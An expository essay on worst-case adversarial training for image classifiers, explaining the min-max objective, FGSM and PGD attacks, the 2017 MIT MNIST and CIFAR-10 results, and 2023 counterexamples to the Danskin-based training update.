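# Worst-case adversarial training: what the min-max objective assumes and where it fails

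## Adversarial examples and the game behind the min-max objective

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an adversary has altered to make the model err. A search procedure acts as the adversary. For each training example, it looks for a small change that makes the model's loss as large as possible, and the model then learns from the altered example. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s, and most of the theory still concerns images. The standard form is a min-max objective, in which the model's parameters are chosen to minimize the worst loss the adversary can cause, averaged over examples. How useful this objective is depends on which changes the adversary is allowed to make.

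### Classifiers, losses and independent data

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives the image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout this literature, consists of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. A neural network uses these values to compute ten probabilities, one per class, and outputs the most likely label. The computation depends on the network's parameters, written θ, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them.

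The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the answer of a model with parameters θ is for an input x whose correct label is y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves θ a little in the opposite direction, and repeats.

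A low loss on old photographs is evidence about performance on new ones only if the training and test examples are assumed to be independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Goodfellow (2018) states this assumption in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture on the security of machine learning. "Identically distributed" means every example comes from the same source, and "independent" means no draw from that source affects any other. Under these conditions, a 2% error rate on a large test set is a good estimate of the error rate on future images.

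An attacker can violate either part of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. Sending inputs that the source would almost never produce violates identical distribution, and repeatedly sending one input that the model is known to get wrong violates independence. Goodfellow (2019) observes in *A Research Agenda* that most work on adversarial examples has dealt with the unusual inputs but still assumes independence.

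Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They found one for every network and every sample they tried, usually too small for a person to notice. On MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, which shows that the direction of the change caused the errors rather than its size.

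They named such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping with that paper, now prefers a wider definition, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't require a small change, or even an original image. The input may also fail to fool the model, which is why it makes sense to measure an error rate on adversarial examples.

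### How large a change is

The small-change version needs a measure of size. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts added to the image's values. Two norms, or measures of length, dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs. A norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a budget ε.

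For CIFAR-10, a common choice is the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the adversary may change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down. A green value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The result must still be an image, so attack code clips it to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. A value of 3 can therefore go down only to 0, though it can still go up to 11.

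An ℓ2 ball allows large changes to a few values, which the ℓ∞ ball rules out. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would cover that change, but it would also cover turning one black pixel fully white and leaving the rest of the photograph alone, since moving three values from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of √3, or about 1.73.

### The fast gradient sign method

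Finding the worst perturbation in the ball is a hard search problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holding the parameters fixed. The gradient has one entry for each of the image's 3,072 values, and the entry's sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only these signs. It adds ε to every value with a positive entry and subtracts ε from every value with a negative entry. This requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

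Why the sign? Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, give the derivation. For a small δ the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \langle \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y), \delta \rangle$$

The last term is a sum of products, one per value, and the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ is at its limit and has the same sign as its gradient entry, which is the FGSM step. With an ℓ2 ball, the same argument gives a step of length ε in the direction of the gradient. Both results depend on the linear approximation, so if the loss curves within the ball, these steps may not be the worst perturbations.

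Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation for why such tiny changes have such large effects. In a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation ε sign(w) shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. If the perturbation's signs were random and the weights all had equal magnitude, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 1.7m. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw with random noise.

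Real networks are not linear, but they turned out to be close enough for the attack to work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave an error rate of 99.9% on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, a type of deep network then in use. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images. (That budget applies to preprocessed images with a different scale, so one can't set it directly beside 8/255.)

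### The standard game

The setting in which researchers usually measure all this is a game between a defender and an adversary. The defender moves first, by training a classifier and fixing its parameters. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A random draw from the data distribution supplies an image x and its correct label y.
2. The adversary chooses a perturbation δ from the norm ball and submits x + δ.
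3. The model classifies x + δ, and the adversary wins the round if the output is not y.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred these rules from how defence papers ran their evaluations. By their count, the rules fit well over fifty papers, many of which never state them. Because the first step is random, the error rate averages over starting points and takes the worst case only over perturbations.

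If the adversary had to commit to an attack before seeing the model, the defender could collect attacked images and train on them, and Goodfellow thinks the defender would usually win. But an adversary who moves second can tailor δ to the finished model, so the defender has to prepare for every perturbation in the ball. This is why the min-max objective includes a "max".

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) chooses the set of allowed perturbations for images to capture perceptual similarity. Goodfellow calls the emphasis on imperceptible changes a misconception and justifies restricting perturbations to a ball by the need for labels. Scoring a classifier on an arbitrary input requires knowing the right answer, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. A point close enough to a labelled photograph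 of a cat can inherit the label "cat". The ball marks the region where that inference is safe. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, so that the test covers as much of the input space as possible.

This also gives him a reason to prefer ℓ∞ to ℓ2 for images. Searching MNIST (without the 1s, many of which look like 7s), he found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in ℓ2. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a 4 recognisable, moved the image by 4.8. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include a real 9, for which the label inherited from the 4 would be wrong. In ℓ∞ the noise has size 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair from different classes that he found.

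Goodfellow titled his slide "Norm Balls: A Toy Game" and called the game the "drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient to study. The game suits basic research because it is clear, easy to score and extremely hard for defenders to win, but it doesn't describe an actual security problem. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to indistinguishable changes and could not find a compelling one. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

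I think the label argument still holds despite this criticism, because it isn't about attackers. But the criticism does show that a score in the toy game doesn't measure security.

### From Wald's rule to adversarial training

Preparing for the worst case is much older than neural networks. The statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a decision rule when the true state of the world is unknown. A rule's risk is its expected loss in a given state, and the minimax rule is the one with the lowest maximum risk across all states. Suppose one rule has risks of 1 and 7 in two possible states and another has risks of 4 and 5. The second is the minimax rule, even though the first has a lower plain average. Wald discussed the idea in his 1945 paper, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, and in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. According to the University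 of St Andrews biography of Wald, there is some disagreement about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

Robust optimisation, which became a separate field in the 1970s, applies the same principle to planning problems with unreliable data. The best plan for the recorded figures may be poor or impossible to carry out if the true figures differ slightly. The planner therefore specifies an uncertainty set of figures that might be true and picks the plan with the best worst-case result over that set. The set must be limited because no plan works for all possible data. Shaham and colleagues point out that optimising for the worst case often coincides with regularisation, which adds a penalty to keep a model simple. In least-squares fitting, for example, guarding against every error of bounded size in the data matrix is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the length of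 the solution.

Neural-network researchers arrived at the min-max objective in stages. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network and got the test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay. But they wanted better accuracy on normal digits, and they searched for the smallest change that would make the network predict a chosen wrong label. The min-max objective instead limits the size of the change and maximises the loss within that limit.

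Goodfellow and colleagues made the procedure cheap enough to use at every step. They trained on an equal mix of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version, and described this as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary's perturbations. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the description is exact. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a score w·x + b, the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x+b))). The worst perturbation lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss has a closed form:

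$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\big)$$

For deep networks FGSM only approximates the worst case, but training on it still cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on random noise of the same size still erred on 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise, so the improvement evidently came from training on perturbations in the damaging direction. The drop in error overstates the gain in robustness, because the test used the same attack as the training. Goodfellow later noted that attacks using more computation could break the model.

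In November 2015 two groups made the worst case the whole of the objective. Shaham and colleagues derived it from robust optimisation. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, credited Goodfellow and colleagues with an earlier discussion of the min-max idea and extended it to other losses and norms. For N training examples, both arrive in substance at

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

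The maximum is inside the sum, so each example gets its own perturbation with its own full budget. The objective no longer includes a separate term for the original images. Shaham and colleagues noted that the inner maximisation is intractable in general, so they used one gradient step on each image followed by one step on the parameters. They expected this to take about twice as long as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues later replaced the single image step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

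## The 2017 MIT networks and the guarantee they were trained for

Shaham's and Huang's groups had summed the worst-case loss over N training images. Mądry and colleagues, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the objective over the whole data distribution instead, so that its value also covers images the network has never seen:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

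In 2017, MIT researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and colour photographs to find out how small they could make ρ(θ), which they named the adversarial loss. They argued that a network with a small enough adversarial loss comes with a security guarantee.

### The objective, symbol by symbol

The parameters θ, the perturbation δ and the loss L (again cross-entropy) are as before. The other symbols are:

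- D is the data distribution, the source that supplies each image x with its correct label y. An MNIST image is a list of 784 values.
- S is the perturbation set, for both datasets an ℓ∞ ball with budget ε.
- 𝔼 is the average over draws from D.

In the inner maximization, θ is fixed and the adversary finds the δ that most increases the loss on each image drawn from D. The average of these worst-case losses is ρ(θ), and the goal of the outer minimization is to find the θ that makes this average lowest. Because the maximization is inside the minimization, the adversary always responds to a network whose weights are already set, as in the standard game.

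The order of the maximum and the average matters. Suppose there are only two images and two allowed perturbations, a and b. A cat photograph has a loss of 0.1 under a and 0.9 under b, and a truck photograph has a loss of 0.7 under a and 0.1 under b. With the maximum inside the average, the adversary can choose a different perturbation for each image, so it uses b on the cat and a on the truck, for an average loss of 0.8. If the maximum were outside the average, the adversary would have to use the same perturbation on both images and could reach only 0.5.

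### From a small loss to a guarantee

In the abstract of the first version, from June 2017, Mądry and colleagues promised a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". In the version published at ICLR in 2018, they changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The narrower wording is correct because the objective covers only perturbations in the set S.

Their argument for the guarantee is that if the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, none of them can fool the network. But ρ is an average over images, so it can be small even if a few images have large losses.

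Suppose the network misclassifies x + δ. Some wrong label then has a probability at least as high as the correct label's. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the correct label has at most 1/2, and the cross-entropy loss is at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693. If any perturbation in S fools the network on an image, the maximum loss for that image is therefore at least 0.693. For every other image the maximum is at least zero, since cross-entropy is never negative. The average must then be at least 0.693 times the share of images on which some perturbation succeeds, which gives

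$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some } \delta \in S \text{ makes the network err}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\ln 2}$$

If ρ is 0.07, the share is at most 0.07/0.693, or about 10%. At 0.35 the bound is about 50%. At 0.693 or above, the bound is at least 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Even when the average loss is below 0.693, the bound is usually loose. It is exact only if every vulnerable image has a maximum loss of 0.693 and every other image has a loss of zero. If the vulnerable images had losses of at least 7 and the average were 0.07, at most 1% of images could be vulnerable.

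*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for not minimising the error rate directly: it jumps as the parameters change, so gradient methods cannot work with it. Researchers instead minimise a smooth upper bound on the error rate, such as cross-entropy divided by ln 2.

But a lower bound on safety of this kind doesn't make the objective a reliable way to rank networks. A network could be barely right on every attacked CIFAR-10 image, giving the correct label a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine about 0.099. Its loss would be about 2.2. Another network that gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51 on every attacked image is always wrong, yet its loss is only about 0.71. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind for cross-entropy and several other losses. Their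 theorem allows an adversary to shift the whole data distribution by a limited distance, and the norm ball around each image is a special case. Using estimates of the worst case, they also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that cross-entropy and the error rate ranked in opposite orders.

### What the guarantee rests on

The derivation uses four conditions, and an attacker who can break any of them is outside the guarantee.

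1. The perturbation stays in S. A small ρ at ε = 0.3 on MNIST implies nothing about a change of 0.35 to a pixel, or about a rotated digit. Making S larger works only up to a point. Mądry and colleagues noted that an adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label. They raised this against the 70% accuracy that Shaham and colleagues had reported at ε = 0.7, using FGSM as the only attack.
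2. Each image is a fresh, independent draw from D. The bound limits how often a random image is vulnerable. With ρ = 0.07, up to 10% of draws may be vulnerable, and an attacker who chooses the starting point can pick one of those every time.
3. The search finds the true maximum. Any search returns some loss that is no higher than the maximum, so a weak search makes ρ look smaller than it is. Dividing the underestimate by ln 2 then gives a figure that the real error rate can exceed.
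4. The model is fixed. The value ρ(θ) belongs to one particular θ, and further training after deployment produces a new network whose ρ nobody has measured. Freezing the parameters is normal practice. Goodfellow explains that engineers can test a frozen model thoroughly before release, but cannot yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing good updates.

The group also had to estimate ρ from samples, since nobody has access to D itself. A low loss on the training images shows that the network fits those images, but checking whether the loss is also low on new draws from D requires test images.

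### Projected gradient descent

The group used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the maximum. They took the repeated step from earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio and began each search at a random place in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, the attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image, with each value's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current, already altered image.
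3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep it within the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

As a formula, with x^t for the image after t steps, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

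where Proj is the return to the ball in step 4. The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

In this example, the green value is again 100, with an allowed range of 92 to 108, and each step is 2 levels. If the random noise moves the value to 103 and the gradient is then positive three times in a row, the value goes to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step moves the value back to 106. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't make that last correction.

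The number and size of the steps limit how far the search can move. On CIFAR-10, training used 7 steps of 2 pixel levels each, or 14 levels, in a range 16 levels wide. On MNIST, it used 40 steps of 0.01, or 0.4, in a range 0.6 wide. In both cases, a pixel value that starts at one edge of the range can't reach the other. For tests at other budgets, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which is enough to reach the edge of the ball from any starting point.

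For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD on every image with θ fixed, then changes θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The group justified this update with Danskin's theorem, which concerns the gradients of maxima and rests on assumptions that deep networks don't strictly satisfy. They ran the attack from only one starting point per image in each batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used. One update needs about eight forward and backward passes with 7 attack steps and about 41 with 40 steps, compared with one in ordinary training.

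### How close PGD comes to the maximum

For a deep network, the loss as a function of δ can have many local maxima, points where no small change to δ raises the loss. PGD may stop at any of them. This would seem to ruin the guarantee, so earlier researchers settled for a single linear step.

To test whether this worry was justified, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for adversarially trained ones. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without extreme outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses.

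Different runs found different perturbations. The local maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So there seem to be many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, and it hardly matters which one the search finds.

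From this the group conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. They thought the class of first-order attacks was broad enough to be useful, since nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients.

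The conjecture is weaker than the condition in the derivation, which requires the true maximum. The group accepted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist and claimed only that first-order methods have trouble finding them. Random restarts are a poor way to look for rare maxima. A search with 100,000 starts has a 95% chance of finding a maximum that attracts 3 in every 100,000 starts, but will probably miss one that attracts 1 in 10 million. In 784 dimensions, a region that small can still be wide. A box 98% as wide as the ball in every dimension contains only about one ten-millionth of the ball's volume.

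An exact check is possible if the network is tiny. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verification program called Reluplex, which either proves that no adversarial example lies within a given distance of an image or returns one. By repeating the query at different distances, they could find the smallest successful perturbation to within 0.001. The computation grows so quickly with network size that they used an MNIST network with 24 neurons in each layer and about 20,000 weights. They ran 90 searches, trying to turn each of ten images into each of the nine wrong digits.

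Carlini and colleagues compared Reluplex's exact answers with those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong iterative attack that uses gradients. Where Reluplex finished, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack had found. They read this as support for the first-order conjecture. It's decent support, but a 12% gap can make an image look safe when it isn't. At ε = 0.3, an image could pass even though a change of 0.27 would fool the network, because the attack would need slightly more than 0.3.

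In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. Following the gradient had first taken the attack away from the best perturbation and into a worse local optimum. Starting with random steps did not help much. This is a problem for the restart experiment, because runs that all miss the best perturbation can still produce very similar results.

The same method produced the best early evidence for adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy of the small network with the MIT procedure and compared the 35 searches that finished on both copies. The average smallest adversarial perturbation rose by a factor of 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these minimums are exact, better attacks can't find smaller ones. The result covers only one small network and a handful of images, but it rules out that the training had only made adversarial examples harder for existing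 attacks to find.

### The MNIST network

Even the full-size MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns. With ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, and FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%.

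After PGD training at the same ε, the 2017 network had a natural accuracy of 98.8% and an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM. One 40-step run of PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and one 100-step run reduced it to 91.8%. The strongest attack the group tried, 100 steps with 20 random restarts, reduced it to 89.3%.

With restarts, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every run of the attack. The last two figures therefore mean that the network classified about 250 of the 10,000 test images correctly after a single run but misclassified them after at least one of the twenty. The extra runs exposed these errors even though the losses in the restart experiment fell within a narrow range, because a small difference in loss decides whether the network misclassifies an image close to the border between two classes.

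These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial images on a different network and hopes they also fool the target. The MNIST network correctly classified 95.7% of the PGD images built on an independently trained copy of it.

An accuracy of 89.3% also gives a lower bound on the objective. If 10.7% of the test images have a successful perturbation, the average worst-case loss over the test set must be at least 0.107 × 0.693, or about 0.074. This lower bound doesn't require finding the true maximum, since a successful attack already shows that an image is vulnerable.

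In June 2017 the group opened a contest for transfer attacks on a network trained in the same way. It kept the network's parameters secret until October. The leaderboard on its page, *mnist challenge* (2017), lists an accuracy of 89.62% under 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. By January 2020 the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had lowered accuracy to 88.25%, and the best entry, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. After nearly four years of new attacks, the best one caused only 162 more errors than PGD on 10,000 images. For this network and this ball, PGD had evidently found most of what other attacks could find. All the attacks may have missed some weaknesses, but the leaderboard is broader evidence than restarts on five images.

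### The CIFAR-10 networks

For CIFAR-10 the group used a residual network, a deep convolutional design with shortcut connections between layers, in a simple version and in a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each version in three ways: on unaltered images, on FGSM images, and on images from 7-step PGD. The budget was 8/255 throughout. The 2017 accuracies on the 10,000 test images were as follows:

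| Network | Training images | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

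People usually cite the wide PGD-trained network, which had a natural accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues described its robustness as significant but "still far from satisfactory". By 2024 the public leaderboard RobustBench had entries with robust accuracy near 70%. The network's accuracy was 64.2% on PGD images transferred from an independently trained copy and 86.0% on those from a network with ordinary training, so an attacker without access to the parameters did much worse.

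FGSM training failed completely at this budget. The wide network misclassified every test image under 7-step PGD, although it classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly. That is higher than its 90.3% accuracy on unaltered images, a sign that something has gone wrong, because an attack should make images harder to classify. The group attributes this to label leaking, in which FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations and the network learns to recognise them instead of becoming robust. At smaller budgets, where the loss is close to linear across the ball, FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable training attack.

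This failure shows how much depends on finding the true maximum. At the end of training, the wide network's average loss on its own FGSM images was 0.00557. If FGSM had found the maximum, dividing this loss by ln 2 would show that an adversary could fool the network on at most 0.8% of its training images. In fact, an adversary could fool it on 100% of test images. The failure also weakens the group's argument that the steady fall in loss on PGD images during training was a sign that they were solving the original problem, because a falling training loss is informative only if the attack is strong. The loss on FGSM images had fallen to an even lower value in a network with no robustness to PGD.

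### Capacity and new images

The group found that robustness needs a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. A simple boundary may separate two classes of points, but it has to bend much more to also keep clear of a box around every point. They tested this on MNIST with a series of networks, each twice the size of the last, starting with layers of 2 and 4 filters. The smallest networks could learn the digits from unaltered images, but when trained on PGD images, they gave the same answer for every input.

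On CIFAR-10, the extra width reduced the average training loss on PGD images from 1.11 to 0.0218. The ln 2 bound is uninformative at a loss of 1.11, but at 0.0218 it limits successful 7-step PGD attacks to about 3% of the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images rose by only about 2 points, from 43.7% to 45.8%. The remaining 54.2% error rate implies an average worst-case test loss of at least 0.376, more than 17 times the loss on the training images. The extra capacity let the network fit the training set, and most of the remaining error was on images it had not seen.

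*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. The paper's wide CIFAR-10 network classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. It still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the overfitting mainly affected robustness. On MNIST the gap was small.

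"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" suggests that CIFAR-10 may have too few images for robust generalisation, and proves that such a shortage can occur in an idealised setting. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, with the two centres on opposite sides of the origin. For a suitable spread of the clouds, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with a natural error of at most 1%. Getting the same error against ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. No learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, whatever kind of classifier it uses. The theorem doesn't give the number of images that CIFAR-10 would need, because real photographs aren't distributed this way. But it shows that solving the min-max problem on the training set can leave a network far from robust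 on new draws from D, even with a perfect inner maximisation.

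## Two counterexamples to the training procedure

The shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues identified affects even a network that has solved the min-max problem on its training images, and adversarial training may not solve that problem. In 2023, two overlapping groups of researchers published counterexamples, one for each step of the procedure. The parameter update can raise the worst-case loss even if the search for the worst perturbation was perfect. A perfect search can also return a harmless perturbation when there is a damaging one in the same ball.

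### Danskin's theorem and the descent corollary

For one image x with label y, write the worst-case loss as

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

To lower φ, training needs to know how the maximum responds to a change in θ. This looks difficult because changing θ may also change which perturbation is worst. A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s deals with the difficulty. Suppose S is closed and bounded, and the gradient of L with respect to θ varies continuously with both θ and δ. Let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. When θ moves in a direction d, φ changes at the rate

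$$\varphi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \big\langle d, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \big\rangle$$

If only one perturbation maximizes the loss, the right-hand side has a single term. The gradient of φ is then the gradient of the loss at that perturbation, so the program can treat the perturbed image as an ordinary training image.

Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger corollary, that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers φ, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The formula takes a maximum over all the worst perturbations, and a direction that lowers the loss at one of them may raise it at another.

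*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a very short version. The model has one parameter θ, the perturbation δ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the loss is θδ. The worst-case loss is therefore |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is 0 for every δ, so every perturbation is a worst case. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, so the corollary implies that lowering θ should reduce the worst-case loss, but |θ| rises whichever way θ moves.

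In that example, θ = 0 is already the best possible value, but the corollary also fails where improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two parameters, and perturbations a and b of some image both give a loss of 1. The gradient of the loss is (1, 2) under a and (1, −2) under b. The table gives the losses after a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01, assuming they are linear in the parameters.

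| Update | Loss under a | Loss under b | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Against the gradient at a | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Against the gradient at b | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Against the average of the two gradients | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent the failure, because training only on *a* raises the loss under *b* by three times the learning rate, however small that is. Latorre and colleagues also found that the failure in their counterexample doesn't depend on the learning rate.

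Exact ties are less rare than they may seem, because lowering a maximum tends to create them. While a is the only worst perturbation, training lowers its loss until it meets the loss of the next worst. Near-ties also cause trouble at practical learning rates. If b's loss starts at 0.99 instead of 1, the step against a's gradient still raises the worst-case loss, to 1.02. A learning rate of 0.001 would prevent the increase in this case, since the losses of a and b would become 0.995 and 0.993.

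Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. In the MIT restart experiment, searches from different starting points found separate perturbations with similar losses, and the measurements in Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, agree with this. The result was reassuring about PGD's search, but it is a concern for the parameter update because many separate perturbations are nearly worst at once.

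The theorem also requires a true maximum, which PGD may not find. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper, describes a case in which the search returns another point instead of the maximum. The gradient there is zero, so training stops. To cover imperfect searches, Mądry and colleagues applied the theorem to a smaller perturbation set in place of S and concluded that an update lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD has found. That is correct for a small enough step, but in the table above, lowering the loss at a raised it at b.

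### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several worst perturbations instead of one. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to text classifiers, sets out the procedure:

1. Find M strong adversarial examples for each image in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss M times, each time with a different adversarial example for every image.
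3. Among all weighted averages of these M gradients (with weights that are at least zero and sum to 1), find the shortest.
4. Move the parameters in the opposite direction.

In the two-parameter example, averaging the gradients with weight w on the gradient at a gives (1, 4w − 2). This is shortest at w = 1/2, where it equals (1, 0), the update in the last row of the table. In the |θ| example, the gradients at θ = 0 range from −1 to 1. Their shortest average is 0, which correctly shows that no direction lowers the worst-case loss. In practice the method uses only M perturbations, so it can still miss one whose loss the update raises.

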